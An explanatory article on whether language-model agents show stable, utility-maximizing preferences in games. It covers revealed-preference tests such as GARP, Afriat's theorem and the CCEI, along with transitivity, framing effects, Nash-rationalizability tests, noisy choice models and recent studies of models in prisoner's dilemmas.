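# Do language-model agents have stable preferences in strategic games? Revealed-preference tests and what they show

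## Utility, revealed preference and the consistency tests

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. It describes each participant, or player, as maximizing a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the player prefers. Economists and mathematicians developed the theory with people, firms and states in mind. In recent years researchers have also tried it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text to answer written prompts. When a model is given a description of a game and asked for a move, it is acting as a language-model agent.

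It is hard to know whether a language-model agent's move expresses a preference. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a piece of text), and its answer is usually a random draw from those probabilities. This procedure does not guarantee that the agent's moves across many games fit one ranking of outcomes. Economists cannot observe people's preferences directly either, so they have built tests for this kind of fit that need only a record of choices. Researchers now apply these revealed-preference tests to language-model agents. They also use two simpler checks, which test whether choices between pairs of options form a consistent order and whether choices stay the same when the wording or assigned role changes.

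### Payoffs and utility in the prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. In one common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
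| **Player cooperates** | 3 for player, 3 for other | 0 for player, 5 for other |
| **Player defects** | 5 for player, 0 for other | 1 for player, 1 for other |

These numbers are payoffs, the points or money that the rules assign. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so a player who cares only about its own payoff defects. Two such players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

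But the rules do not determine what a player cares about. If a player's utility is the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5 against a cooperator, while against a defector cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. This player always cooperates. Another player might dislike inequality and subtract the gap between the two payoffs from its own payoff. For this player, mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1, defecting on a cooperator 0, and cooperating with a defector −5. It wants to match the other player's move, so its choice depends on its belief, the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. It cooperates only if that probability is above two thirds.

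Economists call preferences like these, which depend on other players' payoffs, social preferences. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews the experiments that made such preferences hard to ignore, in which a significant number of people cooperate with a stranger in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma played for money. Game theory allows for this because it never required players to be greedy. But as the three players above show, somebody has to supply the utility functions before the theory can make any prediction.

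Game theory also requires each player's utility function to stay fixed. Its central prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies such that no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. Whether a change counts as a gain depends on how the player ranks the outcomes, so if that ranking shifts between the analysis and the play, the analyst has solved a different game. Economists also need fixed preferences to predict a player's moves in one game from its choices in another, or to write auction rules under which bidders pursuing their own ends produce the result the seller wants.

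### From Samuelson to Varian

Utility functions can't be observed, so in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another bundle cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out the simplest kind of inconsistency, in which the same shopper reveals the opposite preference on another day. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the later work. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule from pairs of bundles to chains of any length. Both economists assumed that the observer knows the shopper's entire demand function, which is what the shopper would buy at every possible price, but no experiment can provide that. In 1967 Sydney Afriat solved the practical case, where the observer has only a finite list of choices.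 Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, turned Afriat's result into a test that anyone could run on data without assuming a mathematical form for the utility function.

The approach makes no claim about what goes on inside the chooser. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared it to how physicists describe a ball on an inclined plane as if it rolled so as to minimize a certain quantity. The description yields good predictions even though the ball has no aims. This is a convenient starting point for language models, because researchers can test whether a model's choices look like maximization without first deciding whether it wants anything.

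### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose an observer records several of a player's choices. In choice *t*, the player faces prices *p*ₜ and picks the bundle *x*ₜ, a list of quantities. The bundle costs *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ, the sum of each quantity times its price. If another bundle *y* would have cost no more at those prices, the choice reveals a weak preference for *x*ₜ over *y*. If *y* would have cost less, the revealed preference is strict, because the player could have bought *y* and still had money left for a little more of something.

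The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles of revealed preference that include a strict preference. If a chain of weak revealed preferences leads from *x*₁ to *x*₂, from *x*₂ to *x*₃ and so on to *x*ₖ, then the choice of *x*ₖ must not reveal a strict preference for *x*ₖ over *x*₁.

It is easy to see that anyone who maximizes a utility function, and for whom more is always better, satisfies GARP. Along a forbidden chain the utilities would have to run *U*(*x*₁) ≥ *U*(*x*₂) ≥ … ≥ *U*(*x*ₖ) > *U*(*x*₁), and no number is greater than itself. Afriat's theorem supplies the other direction, which is not obvious at all. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it, the following conditions are equivalent for any finite set of budget choices:

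- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers *u*ₜ, and positive numbers *λ*ₜ, one of each for every choice, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of choices *s* and *t*. These are the Afriat inequalities.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the choices, which means that in every case the player's pick has at least as much utility as anything else it could afford.

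Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret *u*ₜ as the utility of the bundle picked in choice *t*, and *λ*ₜ as the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought in that choice. A computer can search for such numbers with standard methods. If it finds them, they directly give a utility function whose value at any bundle *x* is the smallest value of *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) over all the recorded choices.

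The theorem needs the condition that more is better. Without it, any set of choices would be consistent with maximizing utility, because a player who is indifferent between all bundles could have made them. Continuity and concavity (roughly, a taste for mixtures over extremes) don't restrict the choices any further. If any utility function on which more is better fits the data, then a continuous and concave one does too, so choices from ordinary budgets can never refute those properties separately.

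A set of choices either satisfies GARP or violates it, and a single mistake among fifty choices is enough for a violation. Researchers therefore usually report a score, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. It relaxes the test using a number *e* between 0 and 1. A choice counts as revealing a preference for *x*ₜ over *y* only if *y* would have cost at most *e* times what *x*ₜ cost. This is the original test when *e* = 1, and as *e* falls, fewer comparisons count and cycles disappear. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which no forbidden cycle remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

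### Two players with twelve tokens

Suppose a player makes two choices, each time dividing 12 tokens between itself and someone else. We write each bundle as (points for the player, points for the other) and list prices in the same order. At prices (1,2), a point for the player costs one token and a point for the other costs two. At prices (2,1), these costs are reversed.

| | Prices | Bundle picked | Cost of that bundle | Cost, at these prices, of the player's other pick |
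|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A** | (1,2) | (2,5) | 12 | 9 |
| **Player A** | (2,1) | (5,2) | 12 | 9 |
| **Player B** | (1,2) | (6,3) | 12 | 15 |
| **Player B** | (2,1) | (3,6) | 12 | 15 |

Player A buys more of whichever kind of point is more expensive. At prices (1,2) it takes (2,5) when (5,2) would have cost only 9 tokens, which reveals a strict preference for (2,5). At prices (2,1) its choice reveals the opposite strict preference. The two preferences form a cycle of length two, which violates GARP. The Afriat inequalities therefore have no solution. They require *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 3*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3*λ*₂, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible when both *λ*'s are positive.

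The CCEI of player A is 0.75, because 9 is three quarters of 12. For any *e* above 0.75, both strict preferences still count and contradict each other, while at 0.75 neither is strict. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), interpret one minus the CCEI as the share of income that the player wasted. Player A paid 12 tokens for (2,5) when 9 would have bought (5,2), which its other choice shows it prefers, so it wasted a quarter of its budget. Harbaugh and colleagues also had schoolchildren and undergraduates choose from eleven lists of bundles of potato chips and fruit juice. The average CCEI was 0.93 for seven-year-olds, 0.96 for eleven-year-olds and 0.94 for undergraduates, compared with about 0.65 for simulated choosers who picked at random.

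Player B buys more of what is cheaper. Neither of its bundles was affordable when it picked the other, so its choices reveal no preference between them and GARP holds. The inequalities are now *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 3*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 3*λ*₂, and setting both *u*'s to 0 and both *λ*'s to 1 satisfies them. The recipe from Afriat's theorem then gives a utility function for player B. With *s* for its own points and *o* for the other's, it is the smaller of *s* + 2*o* and 2*s* + *o*, minus 12. The product of *s* and *o* fits the same two choices equally well, but the two functions disagree about bundles that player B never faced. The product ranks (6,3) above (12,1), while the function from the recipe ranks (12,1) higher. Passing GARP shows that at least one utility function fits the choices, and usually many do.

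The test also doesn't measure whether the utility function is an attractive one. From these budgets, a perfectly selfish player would pick (12,0) and then (6,0), one who cares only about the other player's points would pick (0,6) and then (0,12), and one who insists on equality would pick (4,4) both times. A player who maximizes the total would pick (12,0) and then (0,12). All of them satisfy GARP with a CCEI of 1. A spiteful player, who likes its own points and dislikes the other's, would make the same choices as the selfish one, so these budgets cannot distinguish the two. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models, also notes that a model could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and pursue a terrible objective. A finding that a model is "rational" in this sense therefore doesn't show whether it is kind, fair or safe.

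### Human altruism as the test case

Economists first used GARP on ordinary consumption. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) extended it to dealings between people, with an experiment that later work on language models largely copies. Many subjects in earlier laboratory games had given money away, and some economists were tempted to call that irrational. Andreoni and Miller tested whether the giving was consistent enough to come from a utility function over one's own payoff and another person's.

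They recruited 176 economics students. Students in the first four sessions each received eight budgets, and those in the last session received eleven. Each budget contained between 40 and 100 tokens, which the student divided with an anonymous partner. A token was worth one to four points, and often worth more to one side than to the other. A student might give up three points for the partner to receive one, or give up one point for the partner to receive three. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters carried out one decision picked at random, so any decision could affect what the students earned.

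Eighteen of the 176 students violated at least one of the revealed-preference axioms. For most of them, an infinitesimal change in a choice would have removed the violation. Only four had a CCEI below 1, and only three fell below 0.95, a threshold that Andreoni and Miller took from Varian while noting that the index has no natural cut-off. So for more than 98 percent of the students, a utility function could account for what they gave. If the students had chosen at random, 78 percent would have failed on the eight budgets.

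The function varied widely among the students. Forty kept everything every time, twenty-five always equalized the two payoffs, and eleven gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. The others came close to one of these three patterns without following it exactly. Including them, 47 percent of the students were selfish, 30 percent equalized payoffs and 22 percent maximized the combined payoff. All three types are consistent, but they would play the prisoner's dilemma differently.

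Andreoni and Miller tested that prediction by using the utility functions they had estimated to work out who should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma experiment they had published in 1993. Students who exactly maximized the total payoff should cooperate, those who roughly did so should be indifferent, and everyone else should defect. This puts cooperation between 6 and 22 percent, and the actual rate had been 20 percent. The evidence is mild, because the range is wide and the two experiments used different people. Still, it shows how a utility function measured in simple choices can be used to predict behavior in more complicated ones.

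They also looked for spite, which choices from ordinary budgets don't reveal. In the last session, 34 students received fixed divisions of tokens, some very unequal, and chose what all the tokens would be worth, from nothing up to ten cents each. A student who cared only about money would always choose ten cents. Eight students chose less at least some of the time, mostly when their partner stood to get more than they did, giving up money to reduce the partner's lead. Utility functions that fall as inequality grows could explain the choices of four of these students, but not those of the other four.

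A language model can take the student's place in this design with little change, because the budgets are already written as sentences. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the classical theory presumes a single agent choosing from explicit budget sets, while in the tests on models a prompt stands in for the budget and generated text for the bundle. Rawat would use the results as diagnostics of a particular trained system and would not infer from them that the model has a stable utility function. The assumption of a single agent matters most here, because the experimenter can take for granted that one student filled in all eight lines, but it is an open question whether one set of preferences produced all of a model's answers.

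### Transitivity and the money pump

Many things that people and models choose between have no prices or quantities, so researchers ask them to pick one outcome from a pair. The basic requirement is transitivity, which means that a player who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If the player can also compare every pair (economists call this completeness), then a finite set of options can be ranked, and numbers that follow the ranking serve as a utility function.

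The money pump is the classic argument that a preference cycle is a defect and not just a quirk. Suppose a player prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and holds C. It will pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then holds what it started with and is three cents poorer, even though it preferred what it received in each trade. Player A from the token example can be exploited in the same way. A trader buys (5,2) where it costs 9 and sells it to player A where player A willingly pays 12, then does the same with (2,5), and keeps 6 of the 24 tokens player A spends. Andrews describes indices that measure how much an adversary could extract this way, and some economists prefer these indices to the CCEI.

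Because language models answer with probabilities, testing whether a model "prefers A to B" requires a definition of preference. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used three in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed five models pairs of short scenes, each violating a different moral principle such as loyalty or fairness, asked which was worse, and measured the probability of each answer. The loosest definition requires a single ranking that fits every pair, meaning the model gives the higher-ranked option a probability of at least one half. A stricter definition requires at least nine tenths. The third allows the model to draw at random from several rankings each time, provided that each is transitive. Each model judged twelve sets of scenes. Of the resulting sixty sets of answers, thirty-six met the loosest definition, eight met the stricter one, and thirteen could have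 come from a mixture of rankings.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its twelve sets, four of the five models looked transitive, with nearly identical rankings that put physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging can therefore produce an orderly preference that appears in no single set of answers. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the options were moral scenes instead of payoffs, so the figures do not carry over directly to an agent that reasons before it moves in a game.

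A ranking is also often not enough for game theory. It is enough in the prisoner's dilemma when one action is better whatever the other player does, but the inequality-averse player's two-thirds threshold depended on the sizes of its utilities. To give those sizes meaning, economists look at choices between gambles and add further axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of whether reasoning models choose as people do, sets out the standard four: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that some gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as an outcome ranked between them. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. A player who meets all four axioms chooses as if it maximized its probability-weighted average utility.

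### Changes of wording and persona

The remaining check is to keep the options fixed and change how the prompt presents them. Framing is the wording or story around a game whose payoffs stay the same. Payoffs are the only input to a utility function over payoffs, so framing cannot change its output. Framing does change people's choices. In experiments that Capraro and colleagues review, cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the experimenters called it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". More people also turned down an ungenerous offer when the option read "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it read "reducing the proposer's payoff".

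The order in which two options appear should not matter, yet when Wasson and colleagues reversed it, 26 of 30 comparisons produced a different ranking or a different pattern of violations. In one case, a principle fell from the top of a model's ranking to second from the bottom. Careful experimenters now vary the presentation from the start. For instance, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents each pair in both orders, under several wordings with the same meaning, and with random labels for the items.

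A player's choices can be consistent within each wording of a task without being invariant across wordings, as the twelve-token example shows. Suppose that under one wording a player spends ten tokens on itself and two on the other player, whatever the prices. It picks (10,1) at prices (1,2) and (5,2) at prices (2,1). Under a second wording it spends two on itself and ten on the other, and picks (2,5) and (1,10) at the same prices. Its choices satisfy GARP within each wording. The four choices together violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.75, because they include (5,2) from the first wording and (2,5) from the second, the same pair that produced player A's violation. Player A's choices alone therefore don't show whether it was confused or had two well-behaved utility functions and switched from one to the other between choices.

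*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models, whose choices were coherent about economic content but varied with economically irrelevant changes, by enough to reverse which of several risky portfolios a model would choose. Andreoni and Miller had expected people's preferences over payoffs to be well behaved within a given setting and to shift systematically as the setting changed, where the setting included the framing of the decision and the anonymity of the players. A model whose choices shift in that way still has preferences that an analyst can write down, but the analyst needs to know the wording as well as the payoffs.

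A persona prompt tells the model who it is or what it should care about, for example that it is a ruthless trader or that it wants both sides to do well. If the model's choices change with the persona, that is much less of a problem, because a model that ignored the instruction would be failing at its task. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within it, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. This rule is sensible, but the experimenter must still decide when a change in the prompt creates a new role rather than just rewording the old one.

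## What a test needs when the choices are moves in a game

In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the partner had no decision to make. A student who gave away tokens knew what both sides would receive, so the choice depended only on how the student ranked the possible results. In a game, a player picks an action without knowing what the other player will do. An economist must therefore infer both the player's utility function and the player's belief about the other player from the same move. If the players will meet again, the player's planning is a third unknown, because a player may accept less now to get better treatment later.

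### What one cooperative move leaves open

A single act of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 rules out almost no explanation of the player's choice. The player may value the other's points, or it may dislike inequality and think that the other will probably cooperate. A selfish player may also cooperate if the game is repeated and the other player will cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. Cooperating then brings 3 points in every round, while defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later round. If another round follows with probability *δ*, cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ 1/2. Even in a single round, a selfish player that believes it is facing an exact copy of itself may expect the copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting. A language model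 may also cooperate because it sometimes samples an unlikely token.

Games with different payoffs narrow down which preferences could explain a player's moves. If a player's utility is its own payoff plus *a* times the other's, and it knows the other will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5. A player that cooperates must therefore have an *a* of at least 2/3. If the temptation payoff, which a player gets for defecting on a cooperator, is lowered from 5 to 4, a player that defects must have an *a* of at most 1/3. No value of *a* fits a player that cooperates in the first game and defects in the second.

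The pair of moves rules out more than this one formula. Write each outcome as (points for the player, points for the other). Cooperating in the first game reveals that the player ranks (3,3) at least as high as (5,0), and defecting in the second reveals that it ranks (4,0) at least as high as (3,3). Together these rank (4,0) at least as high as (5,0), which no player would do if it always preferred more points for itself when the other's points stayed the same. A player could still rank them this way if its dislike of gaps grew steeply enough with their size. For example, if utility is the player's own payoff minus 0.0035 times the fourth power of the gap, then (5,0) is worth about 2.8, (3,3) is worth 3 and (4,0) about 3.1. This function is strange, but it would produce both moves. Moves can therefore be inconsistent only with a particular class of utility functions, which the experimenter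 has to choose.

Whether the two moves contradict each other also depends on what the player expects the other to do. Take a player with *a* = 0.3 that expects the other to defect. In the first game, cooperating gives the other 5 points and is worth 1.5 to the player, while defecting is worth 1.3. In the second game, cooperating gives the other only 4 points and is worth 1.2, while defecting is still worth 1.3. So this player cooperates in the first game and defects in the second, which no altruist would do if it knew the other would cooperate. More generally, if the player believes the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it cooperates in the first game when *a* ≥ (1 + *p*)/(4 − *p*), while in the second game the threshold is 1/3 whatever *p* is. Some value of *a* fits both moves whenever *p* is at most one quarter. An experimenter who doesn't know *p* therefore can't tell whether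 the player is inconsistent or is mildly altruistic and expects the other to defect.

### Sprumont's test for Nash play

The formal tests for games assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, so each player's move is best against what the other actually did. This lets the analyst use the other's recorded move in place of the player's belief. The tests therefore check two hypotheses together, that the players have stable rankings and that they play an equilibrium, and a failure doesn't show which is wrong.

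Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, worked out what this hypothesis implies when the available actions vary. The observer sees what the players do in a game and in every smaller game that results from deleting some of their actions. With two players and two actions each, there are five games in which somebody has a choice. With three actions each, there are forty. The record is Nash-rationalizable if each player has some complete and transitive ranking such that the recorded combinations of actions are exactly the Nash equilibria of every game, counting only equilibria in which nobody randomizes. As Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, states Sprumont's theorem, this holds if and only if the record meets two conditions:

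- **Persistence under contraction.** If the players choose a combination in some game, they also choose it in any smaller game where it is still available. In addition, when only one player has a choice and at least one of its picks from the larger set remains, it picks nothing from the smaller set that it did not also pick from the larger one.
- **Persistence under expansion.** If the players choose the same combination in two games, they also choose it in the game that pools each player's actions from both.

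*The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of choices that fail the test, which translates easily into the prisoner's dilemma. When both players are free to choose, both cooperate. Then the experimenter removes the second player's option to defect, and the first player defects. The first player's initial choice implies a preference for mutual cooperation over defecting on a cooperator, and the later choice implies the opposite. Barman and colleagues require each player's move to be strictly better than its alternatives, because otherwise setting every payoff to zero would explain any record of play.

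A player could have a good reason for behaving this way, though. It might reward the other player for choosing to cooperate, but not for cooperating when there was no alternative. Its ranking would then depend on what the other player could have done, while Sprumont's setup only allows rankings over what the players actually do. A player that consistently reciprocates in this way therefore fails the test.

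A pass is also hard to interpret, because it cannot show that two agents are each pursuing their own interests rather than acting as a team. Sprumont showed that when two players choose a single combination of moves in each game, any record that fits Nash play also fits cooperative play, in which the players always settle on a Pareto optimum, an outcome where neither can do better without the other doing worse. Some records that fit cooperative play do not fit Nash play.

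Lee's addition to the theorem tests whether players care only about their lead over each other. That motive turns a symmetric game for money into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Equilibria of zero-sum games are interchangeable, so if up-left and down-right are both equilibria, then up-right and down-left are too. Lee proved that this is the only extra condition a zero-sum game adds. If two players sometimes choose up-left and sometimes down-right, but never up-right or down-left, they are not playing only for the lead.

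These results require a lot of data. *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability* (Galambos, 2011) showed that the record does not need to contain every smaller game, as long as it contains the one-player choices inside each game it covers. It is then enough to check one condition. If every player's choices rank an outcome, directly or through a chain, above everything that player could reach by changing its own action, the players must choose that outcome. For an arbitrary collection of games, the problem is NP-complete even with two players, meaning that no known method solves all cases quickly. The difficulty is that at least one player must have wanted to leave each outcome the players did not choose, but the record doesn't show which one, so the number of combinations to check multiplies with each such outcome.

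The analyst can avoid this by requiring only that each recorded outcome is an equilibrium, and allowing for other equilibria that the players never reached. Each player's choices can then be tested separately. Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, give a fast algorithm for this version, which also handles players who settle for one of their few best actions. They say they know of no available data for running it. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023) developed another approach for games in which each player's best action moves in a consistent direction as the others' actions increase. It needs no formula for payoffs, and they applied it to a model of firms entering a market.

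Games with turns also leave some choices unobserved. Suppose the first player can either end the game or hand the move to the second. If it ends the game, we don't see how the second player would have replied. The first player may have stopped because it feared a harsh reply, even though the second player's choices elsewhere show that it prefers a mild one. Nash equilibrium allows this kind of empty threat, while subgame-perfect equilibrium requires every planned reply to be one the player would want to make if its turn came. Ray and Snyder's *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games* (2003) notes that Sprumont's conditions can't be applied directly here and gives separate conditions for the two kinds of equilibrium.

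### Potential games and an Afriat-type test

Another test keeps the prices and budgets of GARP. Several players each choose a bundle at the same prices, and each player's utility may depend on everyone's bundles. Without further restrictions, this test rules out very little, because the others' bundles usually change from one observation to the next and the analyst can give a player a new ranking each time. Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, note that most data satisfy the conditions for Nash play if nothing else is assumed, so they test for Nash play in a narrower class of games.

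A potential game has a single function *V* of all the players' actions such that, whenever one player changes its action and the others keep theirs, that player's utility rises exactly when *V* rises. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game if the players are selfish. Let *V* be 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. Defecting on a cooperator gains a player 2 points and raises *V* from 0 to 2, and defecting on a defector gains 1 point and raises *V* from 2 to 3. *V* does not measure the common good, because it is highest at mutual defection, which is the Nash equilibrium but is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

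The economist Rahul Deb found the counterpart of Afriat's theorem for these games. As Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents it, a record fits Nash play in a game with a concave and increasing potential if and only if there are numbers *v*ₜ, one for each observation, and positive numbers *λ*ₜⁱ, one for each player *i* in each observation, such that

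*v*ₛ ≤ *v*ₜ + Σᵢ *λ*ₜⁱ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛⁱ − *x*ₜⁱ)

for every pair of observations *s* and *t*. A computer can check this with linear programming. With one player, these are the Afriat inequalities again.

In the twelve-token example, purchases that fail the test for one player can pass when a second player is included. Player A bought (2,5) at prices (1,2) and (5,2) at prices (2,1), which violates GARP. Player B bought (6,3) and (3,6) at the same prices. Suppose they shop at the same time for two goods that both can use. The inequalities become *v*₂ ≤ *v*₁ − 3*λ*₁ᴬ + 3*λ*₁ᴮ and *v*₁ ≤ *v*₂ − 3*λ*₂ᴬ + 3*λ*₂ᴮ, and setting both *v*'s to 0 and every *λ* to 1 satisfies them. Together the players bought (8,8) both times, so player A's purchases make sense if it wants the two goods in balance and fills in whatever player B leaves out. Two copies of player A would still fail, because both would contribute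 negative terms.

Gharehshiran and colleagues found something similar in electricity use across the ten zones of the Ontario power grid over 79 days in 2014. No zone passed Afriat's test exactly, and four failed even with an allowance for noise, but the ten zones together passed the potential-game test. They take this as evidence that the zones respond to each other, but the joint test is also much easier to pass. If every player passes alone, the group passes too, because adding up the players' inequalities gives the joint ones, but a group can also pass when some of its players fail. In the Ontario data, the joint test had 869 free numbers to satisfy its 6,241 inequalities, compared with 158 free numbers in the test for a single zone.

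### Noisy choice

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and a strict test would count many of these differences as violations. Krishnamurthy describes a version of Afriat's test for noisy data. The test computes the smallest slack that makes the inequalities solvable and compares it with the slack that noise alone would produce, so the analyst can limit the risk of rejecting a genuine maximizer to, say, 5 percent. But this version treats the noise as measurement error, which assumes that the player chose perfectly and the observer misread the choice. A transcript records a model's answers exactly, so the randomness is in the choices themselves, and the analyst needs a theory of random choice.

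The most common theory is the logit choice rule. A player picks action *j* with probability

exp(*βU*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*βU*ₖ),

where *U*ⱼ is the action's expected utility and *β* is the precision. At *β* = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as *β* grows it almost always picks the best action. Consider a selfish player with *β* = 1 facing a known cooperator. It cooperates 12 percent of the time when the temptation payoff is 5 and 27 percent of the time when it is 4. The supposedly impossible pair, cooperating in the first game and defecting in the second, turns up in about 9 percent of tries. A single occurrence no longer refutes anything, and the experimenter has to repeat each game and compare rates.

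For the altruistic utility function, the rule implies that the log-odds of cooperating are *β*(3*a* − 2) in the first game and *β*(3*a* − 1) in the second. These differ by *β*, so the two cooperation rates determine both *β* and *a*. With only two rates, the only testable prediction is that cooperation does not fall when the temptation does. A third temptation payoff allows a stronger test. Given rates of 12 and 27 percent in the first two games, the rule predicts 50 percent when the temptation falls to 3.

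Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, extends noisy choice to both players. Each responds noisily, usually by the logit rule, to the probabilities with which the other actually acts, so beliefs are again correct by assumption but now account for the other player's errors. For two selfish players in the original prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate *c* must satisfy *c* = 1/(1 + exp(*β*(1 + *c*))). This rate is about 23 percent at *β* = 1 and never exceeds 50 percent. A pair that cooperates 60 percent of the time therefore can't consist of selfish players making logit errors, however imprecise they are. With *a* = 0.6 and *β* = 1, the equilibrium rate is about 61 percent. These results depend heavily on the logit formula. If the analyst allows errors of any kind, including errors that favor particular actions, some pattern of errors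 fits any rates in a single game.

The choice of game also matters, because the logit rule depends on the sizes of utilities and not just their order. Pradelski and Tarbush illustrate this with two games. In the first, each player asks for 11 to 20 shekels, receives that amount, and gets 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the other player's. People make high requests in experiments, which is consistent with both quantal response equilibrium and Nash equilibrium with randomized actions. Data from this game alone would not have distinguished these theories from the idea that players settle for one of their two best actions. In the second game, which has the same best responses but different payoffs, the predictions of both theories differ from that idea's.

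Cyclic monotonicity is a weaker requirement that does not depend on the logit formula. Take any list of situations, with a list of choice probabilities *q* and a list of expected utilities *v* for each. The requirement is that

*q*₁ · (*v*₁ − *v*₂) + *q*₂ · (*v*₂ − *v*₃) + … + *q*ₘ · (*v*ₘ − *v*₁) ≥ 0.

In words, the player could not raise total expected utility by using each situation's choice probabilities in the next situation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds for every player who chooses probabilities to maximize expected utility minus a cost that is a fixed, strictly convex function of those probabilities. A player who follows the logit rule is one example. Another is a player who weighs utility against departures from a default policy, a trade-off that developers build into the later training of many language models.

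In the two prisoner's dilemmas against a known cooperator, cyclic monotonicity requires only that a player who prefers (5,0) to (4,0) cooperate at least as often when the temptation payoff is 4 as when it is 5. The table compares this condition with the logit rule for the altruistic utility function.

| Cooperation at temptation 5 | Cooperation at temptation 4 | Logit rule | Cyclic monotonicity |
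|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 27% | Fits, with *a* = 0 and *β* = 1 | Satisfied |
| 80% | 80% | Ruled out | Satisfied |
| 70% | 40% | Ruled out | Violated |

The model in the middle row cooperates 80 percent of the time whatever the payoffs. It satisfies cyclic monotonicity, even though it may just be following a habit. The logit rule excludes it, because under that rule a player that ignores a change in utility must have a precision of zero and cooperate half the time.

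### What researchers do with language models

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that had run Sprumont's test or the potential-game test on language models. The obstacles look smaller than with people, because an experimenter can delete an action or change a price by editing the prompt, and can run hundreds of games without the model tiring or learning from earlier rounds. Randomized play is also easier to study. *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries* (Demuynck and Lauwers, 2005) extends Sprumont's approach to players who randomize, but its test requires their probabilities, which a single move doesn't reveal. With a model, the experimenter can estimate these probabilities by repeating the prompt. Demuynck and Lauwers also suggest testing each player alone for expected-utility maximization before the game, so that a later failure is evidence against equilibrium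 play rather than against the player's preferences.

Several recent studies compare models' moves with the Nash equilibrium of the stated payoffs. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested thirteen models in one-shot games without communication and told each that the other players were running the same model. In two-player games, two models consistently did better than the Nash benchmark. This result is useful for understanding coordination, but it doesn't establish what the models prefer. A model may do better because its preferences include its partner's points, or because it maximizes only its own points and expects a copy of itself to reason the same way.

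*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) counts how often games end in a Nash outcome. In one family of scenarios about economic pressure, with 60 games per condition, most models never reached one. A rate of zero shows that the models were not maximizing the stated payoffs in equilibrium, but they could still have been consistently maximizing something else. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt tells the model to maximize its own cumulative payoff, and the description of the prisoner's dilemma names mutual defection as the equilibrium. Because the experimenters assigned the goal, cooperation here is evidence about how well the model carries out an instruction, and only indirectly about what it would prefer without one.

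To separate preferences from beliefs, an experimenter can fix the opponent's rule and tell the player the rule, for example that the opponent is a program that always cooperates. This turns the game into a one-person choice and makes the calculation with 2/3 and 1/3 valid. The method works only if the player believes the description. A player may also care less about a program's points than about a person's.

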